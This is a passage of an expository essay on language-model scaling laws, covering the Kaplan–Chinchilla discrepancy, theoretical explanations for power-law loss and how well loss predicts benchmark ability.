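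The published and refitted formulas also give different forecasts, even though both describe experiments from the same set. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, which takes about 200 times Chinchilla's compute, the refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.88 and the published formula predicts 1.80. That lower loss is about 40% more improvement over Chinchilla than the refitted formula predicts, and it is below the refitted irreducible loss of 1.817. The irreducible loss is especially hard to estimate because no model has come close enough to it for anyone to measure it directly.

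### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement over model size on the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule planned for 131 billion tokens and took the losses partway through as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than those of runs planned to end there. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

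Two teams tested this explanation in 2024 and found that the schedule had little effect on the best split. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the discrepancy to the embedding tables, which the OpenAI team had left out of its parameter counts. These tables are a small part of a large model but can hold most of the parameters in a small one. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with a million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its tables, while a model with a billion others has about 47 million. The second model is therefore only about 180 times larger than the first, but leaving out the tables makes it look a thousand times larger.

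To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the OpenAI team's size range. They then counted parameters the OpenAI way and fitted a power law for the best model size. The exponent was 0.74 with the published coefficients and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, for which the exponent was 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without them.

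Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more expensive route. They reproduced the OpenAI set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time, for more than 900 training runs in all. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Set-up, each row building on the last | Exponent |
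|---|---|
| Original OpenAI method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting figure is higher than 0.73 because the OpenAI team's result was 0.88 before the team corrected for batch size. The compute count left out the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. This understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. In every run, the learning rate climbed from near zero over the first 1.6 billion tokens, a warm-up longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. The batches were also so large that small models got only a few hundred training steps.

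Both accounts trace the error to small models, and both support Chinchilla's equal split. Pearce and Song needed only one correction because they set out to explain 0.73, the figure left after the OpenAI team's adjustment. The error led developers to spend large budgets on oversized models. But it concerned how to divide compute between parameters and data, and neither set of experiments gave reason to doubt that loss falls smoothly as both grow.

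The two laws also give different exponents for how loss falls with compute. OpenAI's is about 0.05, while Chinchilla's is 0.155 with the published coefficients and 0.178 with the refitted ones. Most of the difference arises because the OpenAI exponent applies to the whole loss, while the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the part above the irreducible loss. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found exponents of about 0.05 in nearly every study that had fitted a power law without an irreducible term.

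The choice of formula matters more as models improve. With an exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Starting from Chinchilla, that would lower the total loss from 1.974 to 1.921, or less than 3%. Under the simpler formula, the loss would fall by 11% to 1.76, which is below the estimated irreducible loss. The 11% figure therefore describes the models the OpenAI team studied reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to models near the irreducible loss.

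### Predicting GPT-4's loss

Predicting a new result is harder than fitting a curve to existing ones. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the best-known predictions. OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then fitted a power law with an irreducible term to their losses on internal code that was not in the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss with high accuracy.

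OpenAI's prediction comes close to the strict test of the weak scaling hypothesis, because the company fixed the whole formula before it knew the answer. It also extrapolated across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and if the curve had flattened anywhere in that range, the loss would have been higher than predicted. The main weakness is that outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, data or training compute. It is also a single success, reported by a company that had designed its training methods to make results predictable.

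OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The predictions were accurate for a subset of problems that the smaller models solved often enough for OpenAI to measure a success rate. This is evidence that developers can forecast some abilities in addition to loss, but the method offers little help with problems that every small model fails.

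### How far small experiments can be trusted

OpenAI had the resources to prepare carefully. Most researchers work with much smaller models, and their scaling laws have a reputation for being unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the usual cause is too little tuning. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best.

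No scaling law was visible with only 4 combinations of settings per model size, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and an accurate estimate took 256. Small models need so much searching because good settings are rarer for them. Among randomly chosen combinations, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings at each size will therefore tend to underestimate how well small models can perform, which distorts the slope of the scaling law.

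Lourie and colleagues also found that the method of counting parameters made little difference to how well the formula predicts loss. This does not necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, who studied the exponent for the best model size, over a range that went down to models with under a thousand parameters. The smallest models Lourie and colleagues studied were thousands of times larger than that.

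The results are encouraging, but the largest test model had only eight times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. In a similar check, Porian and colleagues used their fitted laws to choose the size and settings of one larger model, trained with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit. Its loss of 2.943 fell within the predicted trend. Neither result is much evidence of how accurate a 10,000-fold extrapolation would be, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound as the extrapolation gets longer.

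*Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on a collection of training runs called Farseer. The formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large on runs far outside the fitted range as on runs within it. Fitting the formula to a less complete, L-shaped selection of the runs multiplied the error on distant runs by another four. A new formula reduced that error to about a sixth, but with the full set of runs it was hardly more accurate than the Chinchilla formula on distant runs. A very close fit to the available data is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

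The true relation also seems to bend. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest third of their best runs, the slopes differed. They suspected that even their recommendations might overestimate the best size for very large models. Forecasts of loss are safest when they extend only one or two orders of magnitude and are based on well-tuned models that cover a wide range of model and dataset sizes. The forecast of GPT-4's loss succeeded over a much longer range, but the published evidence does not establish how often such long forecasts succeed.

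### What a scaling law holds fixed

Every scaling law describes a particular way of training, and the most important thing it holds fixed is the data. The Chinchilla formula gives the loss on DeepMind's own mixture of web pages, books, news and code, and a different mixture would have its own irreducible loss and coefficients. The best split of compute between model size and data seems to be more stable. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-compute experiments on other datasets, the exponent for model size was 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

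Data quality may change the split as well, though the evidence is mixed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that cleaner text favoured larger models and fewer tokens, with an exponent of 0.578 on the OpenWebText2 dataset. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text. The standard formulas assume that nearly all the text is new to the model, so repeated text needs a different formula.

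Loss also depends on architecture and training methods. A better method can lower the whole curve, so a scaling law does not limit what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Which design looks best can also depend on model size. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer within a manageable range, and found that the advantage of one arrangement grew with model size. Neither a law fitted to one design nor a comparison at a single small size can reveal this.

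Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter, 34 times Chinchilla's ratio. By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model with the same training compute would have had about 190 billion parameters and a loss only 0.024 lower. A developer might accept that slightly higher loss for a model a sixth of the size, though these figures are rough because K2-Horizon's data and architecture differ from Chinchilla's.

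For premise 1, this means that loss falls predictably as long as the recipe stays the same and each model gets suitable settings. A company that changes its data, architecture and optimizer between models cannot use an old curve to predict the new model's loss and has to fit a new curve. These formulas also don't predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues added that, without a theory of why the laws hold, it is hard to know when to trust them.

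## Why loss might follow a power law

Several theories try to explain why loss falls as a power of model size or data. Some derive the exponent from the structure of the text, and others from how networks store information and learn. In all of them, the exponent applies to the reducible loss.

### The dimension of the data

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that these points lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional object in a three-dimensional room. The network divides this surface, the data manifold, into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. The power law follows in three steps:

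1. A network with N parameters can handle about N regions. On a surface with d dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d).
2. Many networks make a linear approximation within each region. For a smooth function, the error of a linear fit grows as the square of the region's width.
3. Close to its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, and so as the fourth power of the width. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

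Doubling the parameters would halve the reducible loss on a surface with 4 dimensions, but lower it by only 7% on one with 40. High-dimensional data would explain why the exponents for language are so small. It would also explain why the law holds over such a long range, because halving the width of the regions in 40 dimensions takes a trillion times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on "student" networks that learned to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated the dimension of the data from the distances between neighbouring points, and the estimates closely matched the prediction. The theory fit language models much less well. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the measured figure for GPT-type models was at least 90. That is still consistent with the theory, which treats 4/d as a minimum for the exponent.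 With 90 dimensions, though, the theory rules out only exponents below 0.044.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same reasoning to data. As training examples accumulate, the nearest one to any new input gets closer. They also found that when model size stays fixed and data become very plentiful, the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the data or architecture. The small exponents appear instead when the scarce resource is the one growing. On standard image datasets, however, the relation between dimension and exponent was unclear.

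### Learning the largest patterns first

The same law follows from ranking the patterns in a dataset by how much of the variation each explains. In photographs, for example, overall brightness explains a lot and fine texture very little. Suppose the amount explained by the pattern ranked i falls as i^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the top n patterns lacks the rest, whose combined contribution falls as n^(−α).

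This ranking is called the spectrum of the data. Linear networks provably learn the largest patterns first. For linear models, Bahri and colleagues derived the exponent α for both parameters and data, and confirmed it on images of handwritten digits. They also showed that the spectrum of smooth data falls more slowly when the data have more dimensions, so the spectral and manifold accounts largely describe the same thing.

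Language models are nonlinear and develop new internal patterns during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the power law's exponent can depend on whether a network develops such patterns and on how researchers prepare the data. The spectrum of the raw text may therefore not be enough to determine the exponent.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn discrete units, or quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. It assumes that a model either has a unit or lacks it, that training adds the most useful units first, and that the frequencies with which the units are needed to predict text follow a power law.

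These assumptions produce a smooth curve, as a small example shows. Suppose unit number k matters for a fraction 1/(k × (k + 1)) of all tokens. The most common unit then matters for half the tokens, the next for a sixth and the next for a twelfth, and the fractions add up to 1. For large k the fraction is close to 1/k², a power law. Suppose also that the loss on a token is 3 if the model lacks the necessary unit and 1 if it has it. After the model has learned n units, the missing ones matter for 1/(n + 1) of the tokens, so the average loss is 1 + 2/(n + 1):

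| Units learned | Tokens that need a missing unit | Average loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.200 | 0.200 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.020 | 0.020 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1.002 | 0.002 |

When the model learns the 100th unit, the loss on tokens that need it drops at once from 3 to 1. But only one token in 10,100 needs it, so the average loss falls by just 0.0002. The average loss curve therefore looks smooth even though it consists entirely of jumps. The reducible loss follows a power law with an exponent close to 1. More generally, if the frequency of the kth unit falls as k^(−(1+α)), the reducible loss after learning n units falls as n^(−α).

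If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many units, and the exponent for parameters is also α. Loss falls more slowly with data, because each additional unit appears less often in the text than the one before. If the model needs 100 examples of a unit, it must read about a million tokens to learn the 100th unit and 100 million to learn the 1,000th. Learning ten times as many units therefore takes 100 times as much data, so the data exponent in this example is half the parameter exponent. In general, the data exponent is α/(1 + α).

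The Chinchilla experiments neither clearly support nor clearly contradict that formula. With the published parameter exponent of 0.34, it predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. With the refitted parameter exponent of 0.348, it predicts 0.26, but the refitted data exponent is 0.366.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell as a power law. The mechanism therefore works when the data are structured this way.

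It is much less certain that ordinary text has that structure. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so unit frequencies should fall as k^(−1.083). To look for the units, the team calculated how training on each of 10,000 tokens would change the smallest model's parameters. They grouped tokens that would cause similar changes, assuming that these tokens relied on the same unit. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

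The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is consistent with 1.083, but also with any loss exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both OpenAI's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34. The loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes rather than in one jump. This could mean that most tokens depend on many units, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

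### Overlapping representations

The quantization model gives each unit its own share of the parameters, but language models seem to pack information more tightly. They represent a feature, such as a word or concept, as a direction in a space. The number of dimensions is the network's width, which is how many values it passes between layers for each token. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to each other. A language model must fit more than 50,000 tokens into a few thousand dimensions at most, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the model also picks up a weak false signal from the features that overlap with it.

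In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress a long list of features into a shorter list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, and then reconstruct the features. They controlled how much the features overlapped in the compressed form. Networks with little overlap kept only the most frequent features, and their loss depended on the total frequency of the rest. That loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the spectral and quantization accounts. Networks with strong overlap kept every feature, and their loss fell in inverse proportion to the width even when the frequencies did not follow a power law.

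When many directions spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m. The errors grow in proportion to that square, so doubling the width m halves the loss from overlap. This rule fails only when a few features are far more common than the others.

Liu and colleagues measured an exponent for width of 0.91, close to the predicted 1, in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. But wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so the effect of width is hard to isolate. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the team's measurements of overlap concern the final layer and do not identify what makes loss scale in the rest of the network.

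### Exponents that do not depend on the data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend this idea to a theory of all the main exponents. They argue that layers behave like repeated estimates whose errors average out, so part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Another part falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) traces this to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident in the right token, each correction gets smaller, and progress slows in the same way for many kinds of data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found the same exponent for the softmax in attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another.

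These rules imply an exponent of 1/3 for parameters if developers increase width and depth in the best proportion, and 1/3 for data if each training step uses new text. At the best split of compute between parameters and data, the exponent for compute is 1/6, or 0.167, which lies between the 0.155 and 0.178 from the two Chinchilla fits. This agreement is notable because the theory takes no exponents from the data. However, the test is less strict than it looks, because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in their main fits, adjusted only the coefficients, and left out models with too little training. When they let the exponent for training time vary, fits to four Pythia models gave values from 0.31 to 0.37.

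### Deriving the exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurements of a text collection. The exponent β describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get farther apart. The exponent γ describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the reader sees more of the preceding text.

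A small sample contains chance correlations, which shrink as the square root of the number of tokens, D. A model can learn from a real correlation only if it is stronger than this noise. The distance over which it can use context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)), and each extension of that distance reduces the uncertainty. Together these give a reducible loss that falls as

D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Models trained on increasing amounts of each collection followed both predictions closely. This is the most direct test of a data-based theory so far, because the team did not adjust the formula to fit the loss curves. They needed trained models to estimate γ, though several architectures gave similar values.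 The models also used only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models can take in hundreds of thousands.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a power law for loss from word frequencies. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Dębowski proves that, under broad assumptions, a law of this kind makes new words appear ever more slowly as a text gets longer, which leads to a power law for loss. With a measured value for one step in this chain, the quantization model's formulas give exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Dębowski notes that these are far above OpenAI's 0.095 and 0.076, but OpenAI's formulas left out irreducible loss, which lowers the fitted exponents. Chinchilla's published values of 0.28 and 0.34 are above the predictions. Dębowski knew of no derivation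 of the law for compute.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) also uses Zipf's law. It studies a much simpler model, which predicts each token from the one before, and derives how the model's loss depends on its width. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two text collections. Unlike the superposition account, the paper's formula depends on how steeply token frequencies fall.

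However, loss can follow a power law even when the data does not contain one. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random walks, which are sequences of steps along the links of a network. The network had about 8,000 randomly connected points, and neither it nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still followed one, with average exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the results much better than exponential curves did.

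These exponents are far larger than those for language. Simply counting how often each step occurs would give an exponent of 1 for data. The experiment therefore shows that loss can follow a power law even when the data does not, but it doesn't show whether the structure of language makes its exponents so small.

### The conditions scaling needs

All these theories assume that training works. In practice, loss follows a power law only when the objective, data, architecture, optimizer and infrastructure are all good enough not to limit training.

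The objective must keep rewarding improvement. Next-token prediction does this because a model can lower its loss only by giving better probabilities. By contrast, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can get nearly every answer right while ignoring most of the picture, so a larger network has little to gain. The data must also contain regularities that range from common to very rare, each repeated often enough for a model to learn it. If the text is too simple, a modest model will learn all its regularities, and extra parameters will not help if the rest is noise.

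The architecture must represent these regularities and remain stable as it grows. In a deep network, the signals that carry corrections back through the layers can fade or grow out of control. Transformers reduce this problem with normalization and with residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer. Plain gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every parameter, also trains large transformers poorly. Most developers have instead used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, or one of its variants.

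Finally, the hardware and software must run correctly at scale. For example, a programming error might leak a faint trace of the next token into the input. A small model may not be able to use the trace, so the error goes unnoticed, but a larger model may learn to rely on it and fail when it is absent. Many early attempts to enlarge networks failed because one of these conditions was missing, which helps explain why researchers took so long to recognise scaling.

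### Disagreements and possible breaks

Researchers mainly disagree about whether changing the data alters the exponent or only the height of the curve. The answer has large practical consequences. Ten times as much data removes 28% to 35% of the reducible loss with the exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues derived, but 54% with an exponent of 1/3.

The evidence is mixed. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on increasingly simplified versions of English, the parameter exponent changed steadily, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists further studies with differing results. In machine translation, architecture, filtering and random noise barely changed the data exponent, but adding machine-translated text made the exponent worse. In models of the forces between atoms, changing the architecture altered the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

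The best split of compute between model size and training data may not be fixed either. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify particle collisions. Without pretraining, the best model size grew as C^0.52, where C is compute, close to the C^0.5 that Liu and Gore's theory implies. After pretraining on more varied and relevant simulations, it grew as C^0.22. Because the task was classification, this is only indirect evidence about language models.

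Liu and Gore suggest that both sides may be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions concentrate on fewer tokens, and the exponent approaches 1/3. To test this, researchers could change the statistics of the text while keeping the architecture and training method the same, and measure the exponent at both stages.

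None of the theories predicts the loss or amount of compute at which a large language model would stop following the power law. In Sharma and Kaplan's account, the largest model size that still follows the law grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the dimension of language. Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that the law could end early if further progress required the model to distinguish details in dimensions it had so far ignored.

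Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to predicting a break. They expect their law to fail when the useful context reaches the model's context window. With the TinyStories value of β, extending the useful context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take more than a million times as much text. The exponent could change much sooner, because correlations in the Wikipedia articles start to weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the change should appear when models have enough data to use contexts longer than that.

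Liu and colleagues expect that making models wider would keep lowering the loss, but so inefficiently that developers would look for other ways to improve them. They observe that developers have enlarged models beyond about 70 billion parameters mainly by adding layers, so further reductions in loss may depend more on depth than on width.

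## Whether lower loss means greater ability

Premise 2, that lower loss brings greater ability, rests on Branwen's argument that a model must learn to reason to make the last small reductions in loss. For example, suppose a stock list reads "17 boxes of 24 bottles, total", and the next token is 408. If a model has learned only the format of such lists and spreads its probability evenly over all 900 three-digit numbers, its loss on this token is 6.8. A model that can multiply gives 408 a probability near 1, so its loss is near zero. A model could also memorise products from its training data, but there are 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers, and one method of multiplication covers them all. A model with limited parameters can therefore predict totals it has never seen better by learning the method.

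The same reasoning applies to the last line of a proof or the output of a program. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team also sees pretraining as compression and uses this view to explain why a small improvement in loss can change a model's behaviour so much.

The argument doesn't show how much ability a given reduction in loss brings. The model also learns to predict what people write, which isn't always correct. If most stock lists contained the same mistake, the best predictor would make it too.

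### The tokens that matter

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are irrelevant to any given ability. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication like the one above, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by only 0.00007.

A slightly larger change can transform what a model can do. Suppose that 1% of tokens are the decisive steps in a chain of reasoning, and that training raises the model's probability for the right token at these steps from 0.3 to 0.82. The loss on those tokens falls by about 1. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by 0.01. Now give the model a problem that takes ten such steps, where any mistake ruins the answer and the steps succeed or fail independently:

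- Before: 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006
- After: 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.14

The model goes from almost never solving the problem to solving it about one time in seven, and its average loss falls by 0.01. But the average loss would fall by the same amount if the loss on each of the other 99% of tokens fell by about 0.01, and the model would be no better at the problem. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a developer starting from Chinchilla's loss needs about 45% more compute to reduce it by 0.01. The developer can't tell from the loss alone which kind of improvement the extra compute has produced.

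Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that weighting tokens differently does help predict ability. They ranked 18 models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The researchers then ran each model on solutions written by stronger models. At each token, they recorded measures such as whether the solution's token was the model's top prediction, and averaged them in ways that gave more weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones. A combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that were not used to choose it.

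Part of that improvement comes from fitting the combination to many of the same models' scores on other benchmarks, whereas the loss was not fitted this way. The best single measure reached only 0.54. All 18 models had also been through post-training, which changes how well a model predicts ordinary web text, so 0.36 may be too low for base models.

### Loss and average scores

Among base models, the relation between loss and average scores is much closer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models of 1.3 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. They measured loss in bits per character on recent text matched to each ability: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code from GitHub for programming, and research papers for mathematics.

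Average benchmark scores were almost linear in loss, with a correlation of −0.93. The scores typically differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. The models came from many organisations and had different architectures, so the result doesn't depend on one company's methods. However, larger models tend to have both lower loss and higher scores, which makes a strong correlation easier to get across such a wide range of sizes. A typical error of 3 points is also too large to separate two models of similar quality.

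Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, went further and used loss to forecast scores. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and related the average error on 17 tasks to the loss, L:

Error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a very poor model, and k and γ are constants fitted to the data. Each equal reduction in loss multiplies the gap between ε and the model's error by the same factor, so later reductions lower the error more than earlier ones of the same size. This fits the idea that models learn the most useful things last. It need not conflict with Huang and colleagues' straight line, because a gentle curve looks almost straight over a narrow range of losses.

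The team fitted the formula to six small models and used it to forecast the scores of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took about 20 times as much compute as all six together. The table gives the errors of the forecasts as a percentage of the true error rate:

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
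| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The forecasts of the average were very accurate, but those for single tasks were often poor. Even the forecasts of the average depended heavily on which models were fitted. When the researchers left out the largest of the six, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above guessing.

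### Forecasting single benchmarks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at all 46 tasks in the same data. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a pattern or followed no trend. This is consistent with the accurate forecasts of the average, since irregularities in single tasks can cancel out when many tasks are combined. The 39% also comes from fairly small models, which score close to chance on many of these tasks.

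Small changes in method also affected the results. In Gadre and colleagues' experiments, scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell as loss decreased. Scores improved steadily in another group's experiments, which used a different number of answer choices. The second group found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses.

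Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. At Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, for 130 experiments in all, and forecast accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a certain increase in compute halves the left-hand side, repeating that increase takes accuracy from 25% to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. Accuracy therefore rises quickly in the middle and slowly near the top.

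Krajewski and colleagues forecast accuracy on 12 benchmarks directly from compute. For models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used to fit the formula, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The researchers argue that predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss adds together the errors of both steps. Their results show that accuracy on single benchmarks can be predictable under favourable conditions. They kept the training recipe fixed, extrapolated over a short range, and left out results less than 5 points above chance when fitting the formula.

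Meta used the two-step method successfully over a much longer range. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers, using models trained with at most 10²² operations. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover higher scores. The forecast slightly underestimated the accuracy of the largest Llama 3 model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the compute of the largest model in the first step.

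Meta's method avoids one problem with average loss by measuring loss on the benchmark's own answers. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores also relied on results from the task itself. Neither success shows that loss on general text would have been enough to predict the scores. Developers also have more reason to publish forecasts that worked than ones that failed.

Even the loss on the correct answer is an imperfect guide to multiple-choice accuracy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that the relation between compute and the probability of the correct answer differs from question to question, and that accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

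In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them relevant documents to read before answering. On the multiple-choice tests, the documents generally lowered the loss on the right answer more for smaller models, but raised accuracy more for larger ones. Judging by loss alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which models benefited most.

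### Whether abilities rise together

A single number such as loss can predict a broad range of abilities only if those abilities tend to improve together. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin objected that nobody had shown this for language models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, provide evidence that language models' abilities do improve together. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages, and looked for the weighted combinations of scores that best accounted for the differences between models.

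The first combination, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second combination gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Ruan and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of two other collections of tests in which one factor explained 85% of performance.

A common factor is easier to find when the models range from very weak to very strong, because the strong ones do better on almost everything. The factor might explain much less of the difference between two models of the same size. Still, the result supports the claim that ability becomes broader as well as greater with scale. It may also explain why loss predicts average scores better than scores on single tasks, since an average mostly reflects the common factor, while a programming score also depends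 on how much code the model was trained on.

Within each family, the overall factor rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The same compute produced more ability in some families than in others, so Ruan and colleagues used the factors instead of compute to make forecasts across families. They call their formulas observational scaling laws, because anyone can fit them to existing models without training new ones. Using only weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of tasks for AI agents. They also published formulas for several other tasks in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well when they tested them on 20 models released afterwards, including the largest Llama 3.1 model.

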